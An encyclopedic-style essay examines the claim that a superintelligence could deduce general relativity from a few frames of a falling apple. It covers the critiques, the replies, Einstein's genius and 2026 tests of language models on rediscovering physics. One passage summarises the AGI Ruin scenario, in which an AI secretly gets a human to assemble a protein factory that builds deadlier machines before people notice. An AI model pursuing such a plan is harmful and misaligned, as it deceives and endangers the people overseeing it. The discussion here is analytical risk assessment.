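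If a pixel covers one millimetre and the machine can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, the measurement provides on average about 10⁻¹⁴ bits of evidence to distinguish the two theories. Even this is an overestimate, because the machine has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, and a very slightly different estimate would account for the correction. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the machine's odds between Newton and Einstein after three frames are practically the same as its prior odds.

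The apple claim is in some tension with "Einstein's Speed", because a machine that has seen three pictures of an apple hasn't learned the other laws of physics that Einstein relied on. It would have to use its simplicity prior alone to narrow down the possible laws, which Einstein did with the help of Maxwell's equations and a century of experiments.

The strength of the claim depends on what "under direct consideration" means. Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis, including general relativity, before the first frame, so for that ideal the claim is true but trivial. A real machine can examine only a limited number of hypotheses. If general relativity takes 50 more binary digits to write down than Newton's theory, as many as 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, rivals could differ from it only in those digits. Including a theory in a list that long doesn't *locate* it in the sense of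 "Einstein's Arrogance", where locating a hypothesis meant singling it out as worth attention.

### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal made the fullest case against the claim in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal grants that the machine would learn a lot from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre shift more than those at its edges, which is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the machine could consider acceleration. But the returns diminish quickly, and frame 21 contains hardly anything new.

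The main objection is that a webcam video doesn't isolate any of the relevant variables. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side visibly accelerate downwards, not towards each other. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, titotal gives a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons and an acceleration of 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared. The force is roughly right (2.7 × 10⁻¹²), but dividing it by 0.1 kilograms gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, about ten times titotal's figure. In ten seconds each apple would move 1.3 nanometres rather than titotal's one ångström (a tenth of a nanometre), and alone in empty space the two would meet after about 30 hours rather than five days.

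Even with the correction, the machine couldn't see the apples attract each other, because a one-millimetre pixel is still about 750,000 times wider than the distance each apple moves. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is seven billion times the attraction. The air flowing around two apples may also draw them together. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure to measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory.

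The machine also can't see the Earth. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, it has to suppose that something off-screen is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls everything down with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship example is awkward for the critique because it is the same idea as Einstein's lift, and a machine that thought of it would be close to the equivalence principle. But it would have trouble getting further. Unlike a spaceship's acceleration, gravity weakens with height, by about three parts in ten million per metre. That variation is a sign of spacetime's curvature, and a webcam can't detect it.

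The blade of grass doesn't help much either. How it bends depends on its weight and stiffness, which depend on structures inside the plant that the camera doesn't show.

Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures in the post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. So nobody could have correctly deduced either theory from them. Yudkowsky was writing about a webcam pointed at a real apple, so this doesn't refute him. But it does show that, because computer graphics can look real, the machine would have to assign some probability to its pictures being fake.

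### Replies to the critique

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he only said the machine would consider general relativity, and that it might still prefer Newton's theory. The critique attributes to him the stronger claim that the machine would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a decent one. That reading goes beyond the text, but it's understandable, since merely writing down an equation among countless others would be no great feat.

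One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* questions why Newton's theory should be the default. Newton's theory and general relativity both predict a force that falls off very nearly as the square of the distance, and to a mind used to curved geometry, Einstein's equation might be about as simple. titotal thinks Newton's theory is simpler because it takes fewer symbols and less code. The commenter answers that a law can be short to state and still be hard to compute, and that a simplicity prior counts only the length of the statement. This seems right, and it also weakens the argument that anyone simulating an apple would use the physics that takes the least computation. But titotal has a good answer on the main point, which is that general relativity looks natural to someone who already knows Maxwell's equations and special relativity, and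 the machine doesn't know them. The commenter had declined to defend the three-frame claim and suspected that Yudkowsky had claimed more than he needed to.

Another defence is that the machine might learn more from light than from the fall. A real photograph contains shadows, refraction in water drops, and coloured fringes where the lens bends some wavelengths more than others. A machine that worked out the laws of light could perhaps then derive special relativity, which is closer to the route Einstein took. Commenters on *That Alien Message* made similar lists in 2008. But a webcam reduces all the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the machine doesn't know what the filters are. The people making the lists also know which clues to look for. Optics is probably the most promising defence of the claim, but nobody in these discussions derives Maxwell's equations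 from three frames without assuming a good deal of physics.

Some commenters argue from the amount of data. One reports that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at only about 500 binary digits, and another notes that a few images contain megabytes, which is far more. A third commenter observes that most of a hypothesis about the images would consist of "bridge rules", which connect the laws to the pixels. The machine has to describe a camera, a planet with apples on it and the lighting, which takes far more digits than the laws do. It might even prefer a more complicated law if that made the rest of the description shorter. If two theories need the same description of camera and scene, the length of that description doesn't affect the odds between them, and neither do the pixels that both theories explain equally well. The machine could therefore learn a lot about apples and lighting from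 the megabytes, but very little about whether Newton or Einstein was right.

On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about the apple. The broader point, that people use their data inefficiently, doesn't depend on that example. As titotal says, no real AI would have so little data, so the limits of a machine that sees only two frames offer little reassurance about real AI.

### How far above other people was Einstein?

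In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence on which Einstein is very close to the village idiot. A mouse and a chimpanzee are a little to the left, and a long empty line extends to the right. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's scale compares the design of brains, and Einstein's brain had the same parts as anyone else's. Hofstadter would be correct on a scale of discoveries in physics. If small differences between brains can produce such large differences in results, it is reasonable to expect a quite different design could do much more, but we can't infer from this how much more. Yudkowsky also notes that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours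 a day has time for 5,760 a month, and nobody comes close to that.

A week later, in *Einstein's Superpowers* (30 May 2008), Yudkowsky argued that we confuse fame with ability. Because Einstein became uniquely famous, we suppose that he must always have had an equally unique gift, and we think a young physicist who hopes to do better is claiming Einstein's rank. Cranks who compare themselves to Einstein also assume he was magical. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein differed from other very gifted people mainly because he chose an important problem, found a good angle on it and kept at it for years. If Einstein had chosen a worse problem, or a rival had solved his first, Yudkowsky thinks he would have been one more brilliant man who never did anything very interesting.

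Yudkowsky had already guessed in *Einstein's Speed* how many such people there are. He doubted that a world-class genius needs more general intelligence than the top one in a million people have, which implied "at least six thousand potential Einsteins" alive in 2008. He called this a random number, so we can't conclude much from it. The world didn't have six thousand Einsteins, perhaps because most of the candidates chose the wrong problems, as he believes. But the necessary ability could also be much rarer than he guessed, or different from what intelligence tests measure.

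A large pool of candidates also makes Hanson's suggestion that Einstein was lucky more plausible. Among 200 theorists, luck could make up for seven or eight bits of missing evidence, and among six thousand, twelve or thirteen. Yudkowsky's list of ways Einstein might have failed seems close to Hanson's view, since nobody can fully control whether a rival makes the discovery first.

Yudkowsky credits the central idea of *Einstein's Superpowers* to *The End of Time*, a book by the physicist Julian Barbour. He wrote that he seemed to hear Barbour "very quietly shouting" between the lines that what Einstein did wasn't magic, and that others could do it too if they looked at how Einstein did it. In March 2013 he added a note saying that Barbour had not said this and that nobody should attribute the words to him. The note appears without its date in a later edition of the essay.

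Yudkowsky is open about his personal stake in the question, writing that he has an important problem and an angle of attack, has worked on it for years, and often meets people who demand to see his "aura of destiny". One commenter suspected that he wanted to disarm this criticism in advance. The commenter may be right, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond the essay, since it offers little besides his own impressions.

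The first comment under *Einstein's Superpowers* contains the best objection. If Einstein himself was the reason that he picked the right problem, persisted and recovered from his wrong turns, then choosing well was part of his genius. In a 2005 article in Physics Today, Smolin reports that many of Einstein's contemporaries did not consider him unusually talented at mathematics, which supports Yudkowsky's view that raw ability wasn't what set him apart. But Smolin credits a driving need to understand nature, creativity and a fierce independence, personal traits that may be just as rare.

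Of all these traits, persistence has the clearest support in the historical record, since Einstein kept working on gravity for eight years.

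## Use in superintelligence arguments, and tests with machines (2008 to 2026)

People who doubt that AI could become dangerous quickly often argue that experiments would slow it down. A cell culture takes days to grow however fast a machine thinks, so humans should have time to notice a dangerous project and stop it. That delay protects people less if a superintelligence can learn from existing data what humans would learn only from new experiments.

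### From the debate with Hanson to "AGI Ruin"

In December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, by improving its own design. Hanson expected slower growth spread across many projects, partly because he thought a capable mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, which takes time to gather. Their disagreement depends a good deal on how fast a better design can turn data into knowledge.

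By 2021 the Einstein example was also being used to support a claim about human reasoners. Yudkowsky was confident that making a superintelligence safe would be very hard, although nobody had built one to study. On LessWrong, a sympathetic reader compared this "deep knowledge" to Einstein's constraints, which eliminated most theories before any test. Another reader replied that Einstein had narrowed the options without finding the right one, and that Mercury helped him out of a dead end. The critic added that physicists also get a lot of data from everyday observation, since anyone can see that a theory is wrong if it implies that things fall upwards, while AI safety has nothing comparable. The first reader accepted much of this, but pointed out that a couple of numbers can't pick one theory out of millions unless something else has already eliminated nearly all the others.

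Both readers seem right about Einstein. The critic's point matters more for Yudkowsky's own forecasts, because a forecaster who can't run a test may choose the wrong candidate as confidently as Einstein did in 1913.

Yudkowsky stated the claim about machines most directly in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect superintelligence to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) The first item says that minds much smarter than ours would learn from less evidence than humans need. There are limits, he writes, but "those upper bounds seem very high", since each bit of information can eliminate at most half the probability of the hypotheses under consideration. (This is true on average, though an unexpected digit can eliminate more.)

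His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself. AlphaZero shows that a machine can learn without human teachers, but it's a poor example of learning from little data because it played millions of games. It could play that many because its programmers gave it the exact rules, whereas a physicist is trying to find the rules of nature.

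The second item describes how an AI might use such an ability. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, and persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that builds deadlier machines. For this to work, the AI must get the design nearly right from existing knowledge, because years of failed laboratory attempts would give people time to notice.

### Thinking instead of experimenting

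In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes a page called *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which concedes that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. A simple formula shows what the argument then depends on. If a human project takes T years of thinking and E years of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks s times faster and needs only a fraction r of the experiments takes

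time = T/s + rE

Suppose T and E are five years each and s is 10,000. The machine finishes thinking in under five hours, but if it needs every experiment, the project still takes five years. If it needs a tenth of them, the project takes six months. Beyond a certain point, extra speed hardly matters, and the project's length depends almost entirely on r and E.

The supplement lists ways to reduce both. A clever reasoner can find the answer in old observations, run many crude tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever guess turns out to be right. According to the supplement, engineers took this last approach with the GPS satellites, which had one clock program that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. It also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after better methods and equipment sped up the mapping. That example supports a smaller E but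 not a smaller r, because the project got its data faster but still needed just as much.

The supplement uses general relativity as its case study. It says that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, and that the wait did not delay real progress because Mercury's orbit had already confirmed the theory. But the eight years run from Einstein's mistaken 1911 prediction to the 1919 eclipse. A better reasoner might have caught the mistake without new data, but a good photograph of the 1914 eclipse could have saved Einstein a year.

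The supplement also praises Einstein for working "from so little data". In 2008 Yudkowsky was more careful, saying that Einstein still relied on data but took most of it from other parts of physics. The difference matters for AI risk because an AI designing a protein factory could use the well-tested laws of physics and chemistry, but cell biology has few exact laws of its own from which to infer the rest.

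### What better reasoning can't replace

In 2022 a LessWrong contributor wrote that Yudkowsky's claims about superintelligent inference, which the contributor had read some years earlier, now looked more like belief in magic. The general objection is that intelligence can't replace information missing from the data, or computation that is infeasible to run.

Chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially, is the clearest case. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. A better theory doesn't help, because small errors grow even when the forecast uses the exact laws.

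Computation can be just as strict a limit. A short program can produce a file of a million zeros encrypted with a 256-digit binary key. Solomonoff induction would therefore learn to predict the file, but a real reasoner without the key faces about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. The laws of nature don't seem to be encrypted, but working out their consequences can take a great deal of computation. Quantum mechanics governs how a protein folds, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for a molecule that size. According to *AGI Ruin*, critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, until DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 did it well. Its success shows that old data can contain far more information than people have extracted, but AlphaFold depended on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

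The dangerous scenario remains possible despite these limits, because an AI could build reliable machines the way engineers do, by avoiding whatever it can't predict. But the limits make it hard to judge in advance how many experiments the AI would need.

The 2022 discussion also included a problem that people could try themselves. One participant described how a patient programmer who had never seen our world might decode a photograph. The data nearly repeat every three bytes and again every 1,024 triplets, which suggests a grid with three values at each point. A short program that draws three-dimensional shapes would then fit the grid better than one that draws flat ones. An opponent replied with the example of a megabyte of sensor readings. Anyone could compress the file without being able to tell whether four bytes are a temperature or a distance, because the table that defines them is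 stored elsewhere.

That June, LessWrong readers tried to decode an unexplained binary file in a contest called "An Alien Message". A contest like this can show how much structure people can recover from raw data, but not what a mind without human knowledge would recover, because the contestants know how computers store numbers and what kinds of things people put in puzzles.

Critics of the original story, "That Alien Message", also object to using it as a picture of AI risk because its humans have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, and ages to do so undisturbed. They argue that a real AI would start on hardware that people control. Weaker AIs would have come before it, and their failures might serve as a warning.

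### Hassabis's test

In 2026 several researchers began to test machines on Einstein's own problem. They wanted to know whether current AI can make discoveries, not to test Yudkowsky's claim about how little evidence an ideal reasoner needs.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test at a summit in New Delhi in February. He suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it rediscovered general relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that Hassabis sees this as a test of artificial general intelligence.

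If a model passed, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, because it would show that the old data were enough for a reasoner other than Einstein. A failure would be much weaker evidence against the claim, since the model might reason badly.

Choosing 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds, because by then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and mathematicians had published the calculus of curved spaces. The model would still have to do what Einstein did between 1912 and 1915, but it wouldn't have to come up with the thought experiment about an accelerating lift.

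Nobody can run the test on the best current models, because their training data describes relativity many times. Zhang (2026) points out in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* that when such a model gets real physics right, nobody can tell whether the answer came from reasoning or memory. The test therefore needs a model trained only on old text, and there is much less of that.

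### Models that stop at 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built *Machina Mirabilis* from text written before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists the underlying model, GPT-1900, at 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments. He then described to the model observations that had puzzled physicists around 1900, and even supplied the lift thought experiment, hoping it would arrive at quantum theory and both theories of relativity.

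The model came closest with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Its output suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is not far from Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it mostly failed on the other problems. According to Zhang, it usually imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

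The model's training text is roughly 16 billion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 300 years. Einstein did much better with much less reading. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's view that reasoners differ enormously in how well they use data, although here the human used it better than the machine.

A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Nick Levine and colleagues built it to see whether a model could anticipate later discoveries, but found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later text can enter the training data because archives contain wrong dates and because newer material gets mixed in when libraries digitize old books. Even a small leak could spoil a test of whether a model can arrive at relativity. If one token in 10,000 in a collection the size of Hla's came from after the cutoff,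 the collection would contain 2.2 million later tokens, enough for more than a dozen books.

These models are also far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. On the historical-knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. So the only models that reason well have already read about relativity.

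### Orbits and invented laws

Researchers can avoid this problem by using simulated data. In a 2025 study, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It learned to predict the orbits. But when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different incorrect law for each solar system.

Many wrong laws can fit the orbits in one solar system fairly well. Physicists since Newton have expected the same law to hold in every system, and that expectation rules the wrong laws out. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model had plenty of data but hadn't learned the character of physical law. Its failure is evidence that the prior matters, but it is little evidence about what a reasoner with a better prior could do.

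Zhang invented the laws as well. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. Three frontier models, which newer ones have since overtaken, read 12 everyday observations from this world. They had to propose rules without using words such as "velocity" or "inertia", restate the rules precisely and predict new cases. Nine of 15 runs passed all three stages, but only six also passed a separate check on how well the rules were organized.

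The lower figure understates how well the models found the law. In 11 of the 15 runs the model got the law right at the first stage, and five of the nine runs that fell short overall did so only because the model restated or organized the rules poorly. Twelve observations were usually enough, but the ones Zhang wrote already implied the law, and observations in nature don't come sorted that way.

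In Zhang's hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second, and no run passed. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change, but they often got the amount wrong because they fell back on ordinary physics. A prior learned from known laws helped them when the new law was similar but misled them otherwise. Einstein may have been misled in the same way in his search for a unified theory.

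### Does scarce data rule out induction?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to argue that current language models can't make this kind of discovery. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference: induction is drawing a general rule from many cases, deduction is working out what a rule implies, and *abduction* is inventing an explanation for something puzzling.

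Zahavy argues that induction can't account for relativity because Newton's theory already fitted the observations almost perfectly, apart from Mercury's orbit. A machine that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to work with. Deduction can't account for relativity either, because it needs premises to start from. Zahavy concludes that Einstein "jumped" to the equivalence principle by imagining what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel, and that language models can't do this because they have no experience of the physical world.

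Yudkowsky agrees that the data on gravity were scarce, but he argued in 2008 that Einstein learned from the other laws of physics. Zahavy accepts part of this. He says that the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and Maxwell's fields prompted Einstein's work, and that a modern AI could plausibly notice it. But he counts building a theory of gravity on Maxwell's model as deduction, so to that extent the two disagree only about what to call this kind of reasoning.

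Zahavy also overlooks a kind of evidence that involves no prediction error. Experiments had shown that a body's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) and its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) agree to one part in a billion. Zahavy cites this agreement to show that Newton's theory was not in trouble. But if a theory allows the ratio to be anything from 0 to 2 with equal probability, such close agreement counts against the theory by about 30 bits. Adding the assumption that the ratio is exactly 1 removes most of that penalty from Newton's theory, because the assumption takes only a few digits to write down. The assumption still doesn't explain the equality, which Einstein took as his main clue.

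Zahavy anticipates the reply that Einstein was looking for the simplest theory. He answers that relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that a machine trying to shorten its description of the data would sooner add an unseen planet than adopt curved geometry. This seems right for a machine that must improve its theory with each small step, but it isn't true of the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument, which compares whole theories and can skip the bad ones in between.

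The equivalence principle remains the best case for a jump. Hla's experiment bears on it a little, because he gave his model the lift thought experiment and it still mostly failed, so coming up with the thought experiment isn't the only obstacle for a model that small. Zahavy believes that a modern model given all of Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest, but this is hard to check with models whose training data includes the derivation.

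His claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is stronger than his evidence. According to 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), when DeepMind presented the paper at a conference in July, AI systems had recently proved the cycle double cover conjecture and helped refute the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. In May, an AI had also disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, a result Mullainathan called a genuine conceptual advance. In all these cases, though, people had already posed the question.

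Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think choosing the question is the harder part. They wrote that, as of July 2026, no AI had made a discovery in physics based on a new principle or a new mathematical framework. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which idea is worth years of work, not to a lack of creativity, since a large enough search will produce any number of new ideas. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that most of the work lies in locating a hypothesis.

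Shalyt and colleagues recommend tests in invented worlds and historical tests like Hassabis's. They suggest that if machines pass these tests but still find nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining theories may be too complex to find or impossible to test.
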